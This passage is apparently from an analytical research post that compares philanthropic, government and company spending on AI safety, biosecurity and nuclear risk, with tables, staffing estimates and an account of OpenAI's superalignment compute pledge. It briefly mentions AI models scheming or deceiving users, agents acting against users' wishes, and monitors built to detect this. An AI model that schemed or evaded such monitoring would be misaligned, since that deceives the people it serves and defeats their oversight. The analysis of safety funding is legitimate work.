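Hilton gave a reason for this when a reader asked why the AI profile counted so few people. Hilton argued that a lot of policy work on ordinary pandemics also helps prevent the worst ones, while a lot of work on AI's lesser harms has little bearing on an existential catastrophe. That justifies a steep discount for AI spending, but not necessarily one of 100%, and the spending is so large that even a very small share would matter. If companies and universities spent $10 billion on AI in 2020 and 1% of it helped with safety, that would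 have added $100 million to Hilton's total, tripling it.

### AI and nuclear war under matched rules

In its nuclear profile, 80,000 Hours estimates that donors spend about $30 million a year on nuclear risk, less than the "at least $50 million" they spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. It still concludes that nuclear risk is probably less neglected than AI, because nuclear risk gets so much government attention. The profile's $1 billion figure for nuclear risk is a more recent guess about government spending, while the $50 million for AI covers only donors and matches Hilton's figure for 2020. The 20-to-1 ratio between them is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more neglected AI is.

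McAleese's figures for 2024 allow a fairer comparison, because they can be limited to donors. Excluding grants from the National Science Foundation, OpenAI and the companies' joint fund, the $111.2 million falls to about $88 million for AI, or three times what donors spend on nuclear risk.

The total for every kind of funder includes those grants, the $32 million for company teams, and an estimate for academics with other sources of money. McAleese's best guess for the academics is $1 million a year, which brings the AI total to $144 million. The upper bound for the academics is $64 million. The AI total rises to $334 million with that upper bound and the £100 million (about $127 million) that the UK government announced in 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, counted as if it had all been paid out in one year. Government and donor spending on nuclear risk totals $1.03 billion.

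| Counting rule | AI safety | Nuclear risk | Better-funded field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors for AI, governments for nuclear | $50 million | $1 billion | Nuclear, 20 times |
| Donors only | $88 million | $30 million | AI, 3 times |
| All funders, low AI estimate | $144 million | $1.03 billion | Nuclear, 7 times |
| All funders, high AI estimate | $334 million | $1.03 billion | Nuclear, 3 times |

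Counting all funders, AI safety was still the more neglected field in 2024, but by a factor of three to seven instead of 20. The high estimate for AI is inflated because it counts some money twice and treats most of it as fully useful, while 80,000 Hours discounts nuclear spending by 90%. But the nuclear total depends almost entirely on that discount. If 3% of the governments' $10 billion helped instead of 10%, the total would be $330 million, about the same as the high estimate for AI.

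### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

No recent estimate seems to cover all three fields and all three kinds of funder. The closest is the 80,000 Hours guide to pressing problems. It counts the same kinds of funder for AI and pandemics and gives upper estimates for both, so it is more consistent than a comparison of the older profiles. But it has no figure for nuclear war, leaves out companies, and explains the discount only for pandemics.

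The guide's tenfold gap between pandemic and AI safety funding is also uncertain, because Lewis's range for pandemics, as the guide reports it, starts at $1 billion. If AI safety gets between McAleese's $111 million and the guide's $1 billion, pandemic prevention could be anywhere from equally well funded to 90 times better funded.

The $1 billion in the nuclear profile is not directly comparable with the AI figure, because the AI figure is a deliberately high estimate and the nuclear figure is a guess discounted by 90%. Using it to fill the gap for nuclear war would misleadingly make AI and nuclear risk look equally neglected. The guide's figure of less than $100 million for pandemic work is also not directly comparable with McAleese's higher total for AI safety in 2024, because it covers only the most effective work, while McAleese's total includes every AI safety grant that McAleese found,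 however effective.

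## What philanthropists spend on each field

Donations for AI safety have grown so fast that estimates from early 2025 are badly out of date. Much of the growth comes from the field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August.

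Coefficient's figure for 2024 is higher than McAleese's total of $111.2 million for the whole field. The public databases that McAleese used leave out some grants, and McAleese may have defined the field more narrowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave another $41 million in 2024, mainly for AI. Donors therefore spent about $200 million on AI safety in 2024, seven times what they spent on nuclear risk. McAleese's figures imply that they spent $88 million, or three times as much as on nuclear risk. Counting all funders, nuclear risk still received more than AI safety, but only two to four times as much.

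### Other donors to AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
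| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit, covering other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Plan; over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mixed |

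Much of the 2026 total is a forecast. If Longview and Macroscopic give only as much as they did in 2025, Astralis stops at $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing, the total falls to about $1.35 billion. Coefficient would then provide three quarters of it. The table leaves out Nvidia's pledge of computing power for safety research in the UK.

Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. Another fund, AISTOF, makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund says this shouldn't change the overall picture much. Deleting BlueDot, Manifund and two other funds that pass on donors' money would lower the 2026 total by only $68 million, or less than 4%.

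Coefficient's own figure for its giving in 2025 is $351 million, while Manifund's is $409 million. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks, and those lists may include grants for other causes. With Coefficient's figure, the total for all donors in 2025 is about $510 million.

### Money promised and money paid out

Coefficient reports the money it commits each year, and its largest grants often cover several years. It has committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total but fund only about $58 million of work a year.

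Coefficient doesn't publish a payment schedule for all its grants, so its yearly spending can only be estimated roughly. If it paid every grant in equal yearly installments, starting in the year of the award, it would pay out about $680 million for AI safety in 2026 with two installments, or about $510 million with three. A commitment of $1 billion may therefore mean only half to two thirds as much spending in 2026, with the rest to follow in 2027 and 2028.

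Coefficient says it is in a hurry partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, whose money depends partly on AI companies' share listings (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient wants organizations to grow now so that they can use that money well. Some of its current spending therefore builds the field's capacity and will affect safety later.

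### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could be a much larger donor. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made only about $41 million in grants that year. Nearly all of that seems to have gone to community groups, since OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million for 208 of them in December 2025. This explains the zero in Manifund's table.

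The foundation has since promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but most of that isn't for AI safety either. It also covers medical research, jobs and community grants. For example, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba heads the foundation's relevant program, AI resilience. In June 2026, he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program has four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. Zaremba did not say how much each area would get, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

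Manifund counts its entire $250 million estimate for this program as AI safety spending. If the four areas got equal shares, about $63 million would go to model safety and another $63 million would count as biosecurity. The total for AI safety would then fall from $1.85 billion to $1.66 billion. The equal split is only an illustration, but counting the whole program clearly overstates spending on AI safety.

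The foundation has also paid out much less than it has promised. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and paid nearly $200 million. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing, put approved commitments at $1 billion by December and payments at several hundred million dollars.

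An analyst could reasonably count these grants as company money, because the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. The lower total of $1.35 billion leaves them out.

### Biosecurity

Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, they would pass $200 million by the end of the year. Its AI grants have grown about as fast, so they are still around five times as large.

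Nobody seems to publish a list of biosecurity donors like Manifund's for AI, so total philanthropic spending on biosecurity is harder to estimate. One of the few OpenAI Foundation grants with a public amount gives $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* says the money should cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million for research on how well AI models' benchmark scores predict what the models can do in real biology labs, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

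These grants and Coefficient's $150 million bring the known total for 2026 to about $170 million. The true figure is certainly higher, because the total leaves out smaller donors and the grants Coefficient has made since September. To match the AI figures, the total excludes health foundations' ordinary work on vaccines and disease surveillance.

The Hewlett grant could count as either AI safety or biosecurity. So could a project that Scientific American describes, in which OpenAI is paying the Nuclear Threat Initiative to set up an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. SecureBio has one team that detects pathogens and another that tests AI models for dangerous biological knowledge, so sorting grants by recipient would put both teams in the same field.

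### Nuclear security after MacArthur

Donations for nuclear security have shrunk. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, gives yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants:

| Year | Donations for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
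| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

People usually blame the fall in philanthropic funding for nuclear security on the MacArthur Foundation's exit. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* describes MacArthur as one of the field's largest and most important supporters for more than 40 years. In 2015, the foundation began to concentrate on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. In early 2021, it announced that it would make a last set of nuclear grants and stop in 2023. Valerie Chang, who ran the nuclear program, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the foundation based this decision on the review's findings.

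MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* puts the foundation's final nuclear grants at over $30 million between 2020 and 2023. One recipient planned to use its award for an endowment to fund a nuclear policy fellowship permanently, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. Other organizations faced an immediate funding gap. John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that it was losing $335,000 a year from a budget of around $1.2 million.

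MacArthur's exit probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because donations had already fallen by 40% in 2019. If the database records multi-year grants in the year they were awarded, a few large awards in 2018 could also make the drop look steeper than it was.

The main attempt to rebuild the field is a consortium that the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, launched in April 2025. It started with $10.2 million for two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its other founding members are Longview, Founders Pledge (which advises entrepreneurs on giving) and the foundation PAX sapiens. Carnegie later announced that the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation had joined. In the first round, nearly 500 applicants competed for grants, and 12 projects received a total of $5.44 million, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR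 Fund Impact Report 2025*.

The consortium's budget averages about $5 million a year, less than a tenth of the drop in annual donations between 2018 and 2021. Not all of this is new money, because Carnegie was already a major nuclear funder. Members keep control of their own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, so adding their nuclear grants to the consortium's total would count the same money twice.

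Longview and Founders Pledge also fund nuclear work outside the consortium, but neither has come close to matching MacArthur's peak nuclear funding. Longview directed over $75 million to all causes in 2025, including more than $60 million to AI. That left roughly $15 million for everything else, including its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Founders Pledge received $10.8 million in 2025 for its work on catastrophic risks, which also includes AI and pandemics. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three grants from October 2026, all related to nuclear weapons and totaling $250,000.

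Some general funds for catastrophic risks are also closing. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that Longview is ending its Emerging Challenges Fund and that a Transformative AI Fund has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund. The organization is now evaluating Longview's nuclear fund and may recommend it.

80,000 Hours' estimate of about $30 million a year is still the best recent figure for donations to nuclear security. If it excludes both the consortium and all of Longview's $15 million, the total would be about $50 million.

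### Which way the omissions cut

Comparisons that count only philanthropic spending leave out AI companies' own safety teams, and a common complaint is that this makes AI safety look more neglected than it is. They also leave out governments, which pay for most biological and nuclear security. The complaint is right only if adding the missing money would increase AI safety's total by a larger factor than the total for the field it is compared with.

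80,000 Hours estimates that governments spend $1 billion a year on nuclear security, after a steep discount for usefulness. Governments spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026), but the estimate leaves out almost all of that. Adding the $1 billion to donors' $30 million makes the nuclear total 34 times as large. For AI safety's total to grow by the same factor from donors' $1.35 billion, companies and governments would have to spend about $45 billion a year on it. The table repeats the calculation for biosecurity, using the low and high estimates of useful spending on pandemics. The ranges in the last column come from the two totals for AI donors, $1.35 billion and $1.85 billion.

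| Field compared with AI safety | Donors | Left-out government money | Left-out AI safety money needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, low estimate | $170 million | $1 billion | $8–11 billion |
| Biosecurity, high estimate | $170 million | $10 billion | $79–109 billion |
| Nuclear security | $30 million | $1 billion | $45–62 billion |

Even the smallest of these amounts, $8 billion, is about 250 times McAleese's old estimate for company safety teams. Unless companies and governments now spend at least that much on AI safety, comparing only philanthropic spending makes AI safety look less neglected than it is, which is the opposite of the complaint.

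Counting government spending can change the ranking. Donors give AI safety roughly 8 to 11 times as much as biosecurity and 45 to 62 times as much as nuclear security. With the high estimate of government spending, biosecurity gets 5 to 8 times as much in total as donors give to AI safety. With the low estimate, AI safety donors alone still spend more than everyone working on either of the other problems, but only 15% to 80% more. The low-estimate comparison makes AI safety look less neglected because it discounts government money but not donor money.

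In 2017, leaving out government spending also made nuclear security look more neglected than it was, but this mattered less because AI safety was more neglected either way. Donors gave nuclear security about seven times the $10.5 million that Farquhar forecast for AI safety. Adding $1 billion of government spending on nuclear security would have raised the ratio to about 100.

The complaint does apply to comparisons between different types of funders, such as comparing $50 million from donors for AI safety with $1 billion from governments for preventing nuclear war.

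Comparing only philanthropic spending is right for some decisions, such as whether to fund work that is independent of governments and AI companies. Governments rarely pay outsiders to campaign against their own weapons programs, and AI companies have little reason to fund their critics. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from governments and major AI companies. For a donor who wants to support independent work, nuclear security is by far the most neglected of the three fields.

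That doesn't guarantee that the next nuclear grant would do more good. The consortium funded about one in forty of its applicants, but a high rejection rate is weak evidence that a field is short of money. An AI safety round run through Manifund in 2026 funded only 33 of 581 applications, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. Coefficient, with far more to spend, also expects to keep turning down good proposals.

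## What AI companies spend on safety teams

Donor totals exclude spending on safety teams inside AI companies. None of these companies seems to publish a safety budget, and few disclose how many safety staff they employ, so any figure for this spending relies on outside estimates of staff numbers and pay.

### What the companies disclose

The most direct attempt to count safety staff is the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. The survey asked each company to list its technical safety teams, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the number of full-time technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies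 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it had reported 20 to 30, but that figure also covered its evaluation team and its post-training team, which turns a raw model into a finished product. Z.ai may therefore have changed what it counted rather than cut its safety staff.

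The best-known outside count of AI safety staff comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff in total, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Olson called the count "a rough estimate".

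| Company | Safety staff |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | No number disclosed; outside count of about 200 |
| Anthropic | No number disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | No number disclosed |
| Meta | No number disclosed |
| xAI | No number disclosed; outside reports of two or three |
| Z.ai | 20–30 in 2025, "10+" in 2026 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No number disclosed |

If Olson's tally includes the figures for OpenAI and xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them. That seems low, since Anthropic alone listed teams for alignment, interpretability, testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. But Mentat points out that nobody has defined "safety role" for these figures. The total could change a lot depending on whether it includes alignment researchers, policy staff or people who handle abusive users.

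The count may also be out of date. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary blog post, put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March and reported that the company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If safety staff grew at the same rate, OpenAI's 200 would become about 356. That is probably too high, because much of the hiring is in other areas. Epoch AI analyzed job postings and found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's openings, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's.

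### From headcount to cost

McAleese's older estimate of $32 million a year shows how to turn a headcount into a budget. It multiplies each company's safety staff by the full cost per person, including overheads:

| Company | Safety staff | Full cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 |

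The midpoints of the ranges give 60 people and about $30.5 million, close to McAleese's result. With Olson's 373 people and McAleese's top rate of $600,000 per person, the total is $224 million, or seven times the old estimate. Nearly all of that increase comes from the larger headcount.

Pay has also gone up. Fortune (2026) compares the salaries that AI labs now offer to those of professional athletes, and says equity can make early employees billionaires. But these packages go to elite researchers, and we can't infer from them what an ordinary member of a safety team earns. If the full cost per person is now $1.5 million a year, the 373 people cost $560 million a year. At $3 million per person, they cost $1.1 billion. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the total depends on pay.

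As Farquhar warned when discussing researchers who moved to OpenAI, higher pay doesn't buy proportionally more research. Dollar totals for company safety teams therefore overstate how much the field has grown, especially when companies pay in shares that have risen sharply in value.

### Six kinds of safety work

Companies use "safety" for several very different kinds of work. The table sorts them by whether they reduce the risk of a catastrophe, whether they also make models more capable, and whether a company would do them for profit anyway. These classifications are judgments, and people who work on AI disagree about some of them.

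| Kind of work | Reduces catastrophic risk | Raises capability | Profitable anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Probably | Sometimes | Partly |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | If the results affect decisions | Rarely | Partly |
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | No | Partly |
| Information security | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Content moderation | Very little | No | Yes |
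| Training models to obey users | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Alignment and interpretability research comes closest to what donors mean by AI safety. OpenAI's list of projects includes reading a model's internal workings, checking whether its written reasoning is faithful, and detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It isn't clear how much protection this work gives. Some of the seven outside experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute questioned both interpretability and the monitoring of written reasoning on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". Companies also have some commercial reason to do this research, because customers don't want agents that deceive them.

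Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They reduce risk only if somebody acts on a bad result. The panel found no procedure at xAI linking a failed test to the decision to release a model. Laws now give companies another reason to test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

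Safeguards against misuse include teams that ban malicious users and filters that block dangerous requests. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen directly addresses a catastrophic risk. Similar filters stop fraud and embarrassing output, which a company would want to prevent anyway.

Information security keeps thieves from copying a model. A stolen model could end up with a hostile government or a criminal group, which could remove its safeguards. But the model is also the company's most valuable property, so even a company unconcerned about catastrophes would pay for most of this protection.

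Content moderation, broadly meaning the prevention of everyday harm to users, has become more urgent since families began suing AI companies over suicides. OpenAI now tests its models in simulated conversations about self-harm before releasing them, and has funded outside research on AI and mental health from a $2 million grant budget. This work may save lives but does little to prevent a catastrophe.

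Spending on training models to obey users is the hardest kind to classify. Early alignment researchers developed this training partly as a safety technique, and a model that ignores instructions is hazardous. But the training also turned language models into products, and companies would have nothing to sell without it.

### The safetywashing test

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for distinguishing safety progress from general progress without relying on intuition. The test checks whether models that are more capable overall also score better on a given safety benchmark. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

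"Safetywashing" first gave each model a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. It used principal component analysis to find the combination of results that best separates strong models from weak ones. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. The paper then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and the paper treated anything below 40% as low.

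They also checked each safety benchmark against the computing power used to train the models, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26. The results for two benchmarks that people use to measure alignment with human preferences were:

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (80 conversations graded by a model) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
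| Chatbot Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score on these tests just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and concluded that people can't reliably guess which ones measure something separate from capabilities.

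This is good evidence against counting all obedience training as safety work. It is weaker evidence about how much of a safety team's work is useful, because the study tested benchmarks, not budgets. The models also ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Across that range, size will largely determine almost any ranking, even if a particular training method makes a real difference between two models of the same size. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as the paper notes.

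The test can also identify work that deserves more money. A negative correlation means models get less safe as they become more capable. Ordinary product development won't fix such a problem, so research on it is the least likely to be redundant.

### Publications as a check on staffing

A company's publications are another way to estimate how much of its effort goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) sorts AI companies' published research to check whether they deserve their safety reputations. People in the safety community commonly rank Anthropic first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, with Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba last.

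Commenters found several problems with using publications this way. The first version of the study left out many of Anthropic's shorter safety posts, which made the company look less focused on safety than it is. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share but has nothing to do with how it develops language models. All the labs keep most of their research on making language models more capable secret but have little reason to hide safety research. This raises every company's safety share, so a lab could publish mostly safety papers and still spend only a few percent of its budget on safety.

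Counts of company or conference papers also don't measure how much work each paper takes. One student may write a paper in a few months, while a large team may spend a year on another, so these counts can't replace a headcount.

### Whether safety work can be separated from product work

People at AI companies often object to this kind of sorting, arguing that safety is part of building a good model and that a list of safety teams misses most of it. For example, OpenAI said in its answers to the 2026 survey that it monitors all its standard internal coding agents. One of its strongest models reads everything an agent does and raises an alert if the agent seems to be acting against its user's wishes. Engineers outside the safety teams may have built much of that system, and its running costs may not appear in any safety budget.

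If safety helps to sell models, AI companies will pay for some of it without pressure from donors or governments. Fortune (2025) credits Anthropic's safety-first approach with winning over large companies. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic had 32% of the business market, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%, though OpenAI disputes the figures.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that safety should be part of every stage of AI development, as it is for other complex systems. Its writer added that this was not an argument against employing safety staff. A reader replied that OpenAI had closed a safety department because the department's leaders had left in protest at how lightly the company took their concerns. The reader said the closure was not meant to spread the department's work through the company.

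The labs are right that a headcount misses some useful work, but this doesn't explain why they won't publish one. The survey asked companies to count each person once, by their main team. Companies can do this even where the work overlaps, and Z.ai did. If safety and capability are as hard to separate as the labs say, outsiders have more reason to be careful about a company's own description of its spending, because the company could count almost any improvement to a model as safety work.

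### A low, middle and high total

No company publishes how many people do each of the six kinds of work, so the staff numbers used to calculate the total below are illustrative. The total assumes that the first three kinds employ Olson's 373 people between them, rounded to 375, and that each of the other three employs another 150.

| | Staff | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
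| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 190 | 0 | 95 | 190 |
| Information security | 150 | 0 | 75 | 150 |
| Content moderation | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Training models to obey users | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| **People counted** | **825** | **185** | **355** | **825** |
| Full cost per person | | $600,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| **Total per year** | | **$111 million** | **$533 million** | **$2.5 billion** |

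The low total includes only research and testing. The middle total adds half of the work on misuse and security, assuming the other half is ordinary business protection. The high total includes everything a company might call safety. It almost certainly overstates the cost because it includes content moderators, few of whom earn as much as a sought-after researcher.

The estimate depends about equally on pay and on which work counts as safety. At $1.5 million per person, the total ranges from $278 million to $1.2 billion across the counting rules. Under the middle rule, it ranges from $213 million to $1.1 billion, depending on pay. If OpenAI's safety staff grew in line with its workforce this year, and the new staff had the same mix of jobs, the middle total would rise by about 40%, to around $750 million. These totals exclude computing power beyond ordinary overheads.

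Companies' safety teams therefore probably cost less than the $1.35 billion to $1.85 billion that donors plan to give in 2026. This is surprising because the companies are much richer. The conclusion could be wrong if companies employ many more safety staff than Olson counted, but at the middle rate of pay they would need at least 900 people, rather than 355, doing work that meets the middle rule to match the donors.

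Adding the middle total for company teams to donors' money brings AI safety spending to between $1.9 billion and $2.4 billion. That is 1.6 to 2 times as much as biosecurity gets under the low estimate of government spending on pandemics. Under the high estimate, biosecurity still gets four to five times as much as AI safety, down from five to eight times when only donors' money is counted for AI safety.

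Even the high total is less than a third of the $8 billion needed to offset the government money missing from the comparison of donors. The high total also includes content moderation, so it should be compared with the full $130 billion for biosecurity rather than a discounted estimate for pandemics.

### Whether the money buys independent work

A safety team may cost a lot but have little influence on what its company does. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and moved its seven members to other jobs, according to Intelligibberish. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly that same month and warned of the risks. One of them had led Anthropic's research on safeguards.

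These departures hardly change the headcount, because seven people are less than 4% of OpenAI's estimated 200 safety staff. Reassigned staff may also go on doing similar work. Whether the remaining staff can report bad news matters more.

That question arose at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company fired three employees. They say it punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). If the employees are right, their former colleagues have a reason to keep quiet, and OpenAI's safety budget buys less than its size suggests. But the firings are weak evidence about independence if OpenAI is right, and the public evidence doesn't settle which account is true. It would therefore be a mistake to discount the company's spending because of the firings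 alone.

How companies make decisions is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one dispute. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute also found it unclear whether any body within Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and it criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, so it isn't neutral. Still, a safety team that management can overrule is not a full substitute for outside researchers and critics, even if it has more money and better access to the models.

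Companies also pay for some outside research, but their main joint effort is small. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund totals just over $10 million and that 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, had received over $5 million. The projects include a system for detecting AI agents that scheme and another for detecting disguised biological threats, the second of which could equally count as biosecurity.

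Spread over three years, the whole fund comes to about $3.5 million a year, less than 1% of the middle estimate of what companies spend on their own safety teams. Some of the fund's money came from the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and other donors rather than from companies. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, the companies' own trade body, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

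## Computing power set aside for safety research

The middle estimate of $533 million a year for company safety teams leaves out large computing costs, which could exceed payroll. Researchers have to run a frontier model many times under slightly different conditions to find out whether it deceives its users, and testing a new training method means training models with and without it. A company that runs these experiments on its own chips pays no outside supplier for each one, so there is no published price.

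AI agents alone can now cost as much as the people who use them. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent time a day at customer prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, which equals McAleese's highest estimate of the full cost of employing a safety researcher.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

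OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power ("compute") for safety research in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team that would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to computing power that OpenAI had, or had arranged to get, as of July 2023. A South China Morning Post headline described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which would soon have been a much larger amount as the company secured more.

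The phrase "over the next four years" was vaguer. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. The table shows what each would mean if the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The exact split in the last row is illustrative.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
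|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

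Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to their account. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because under the third reading a tiny share in the first year would have been on schedule. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count. The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI published two long posts about its use of compute and its safeguards in August and September 2026, and neither mentions the pledge.

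### The cost of monitoring

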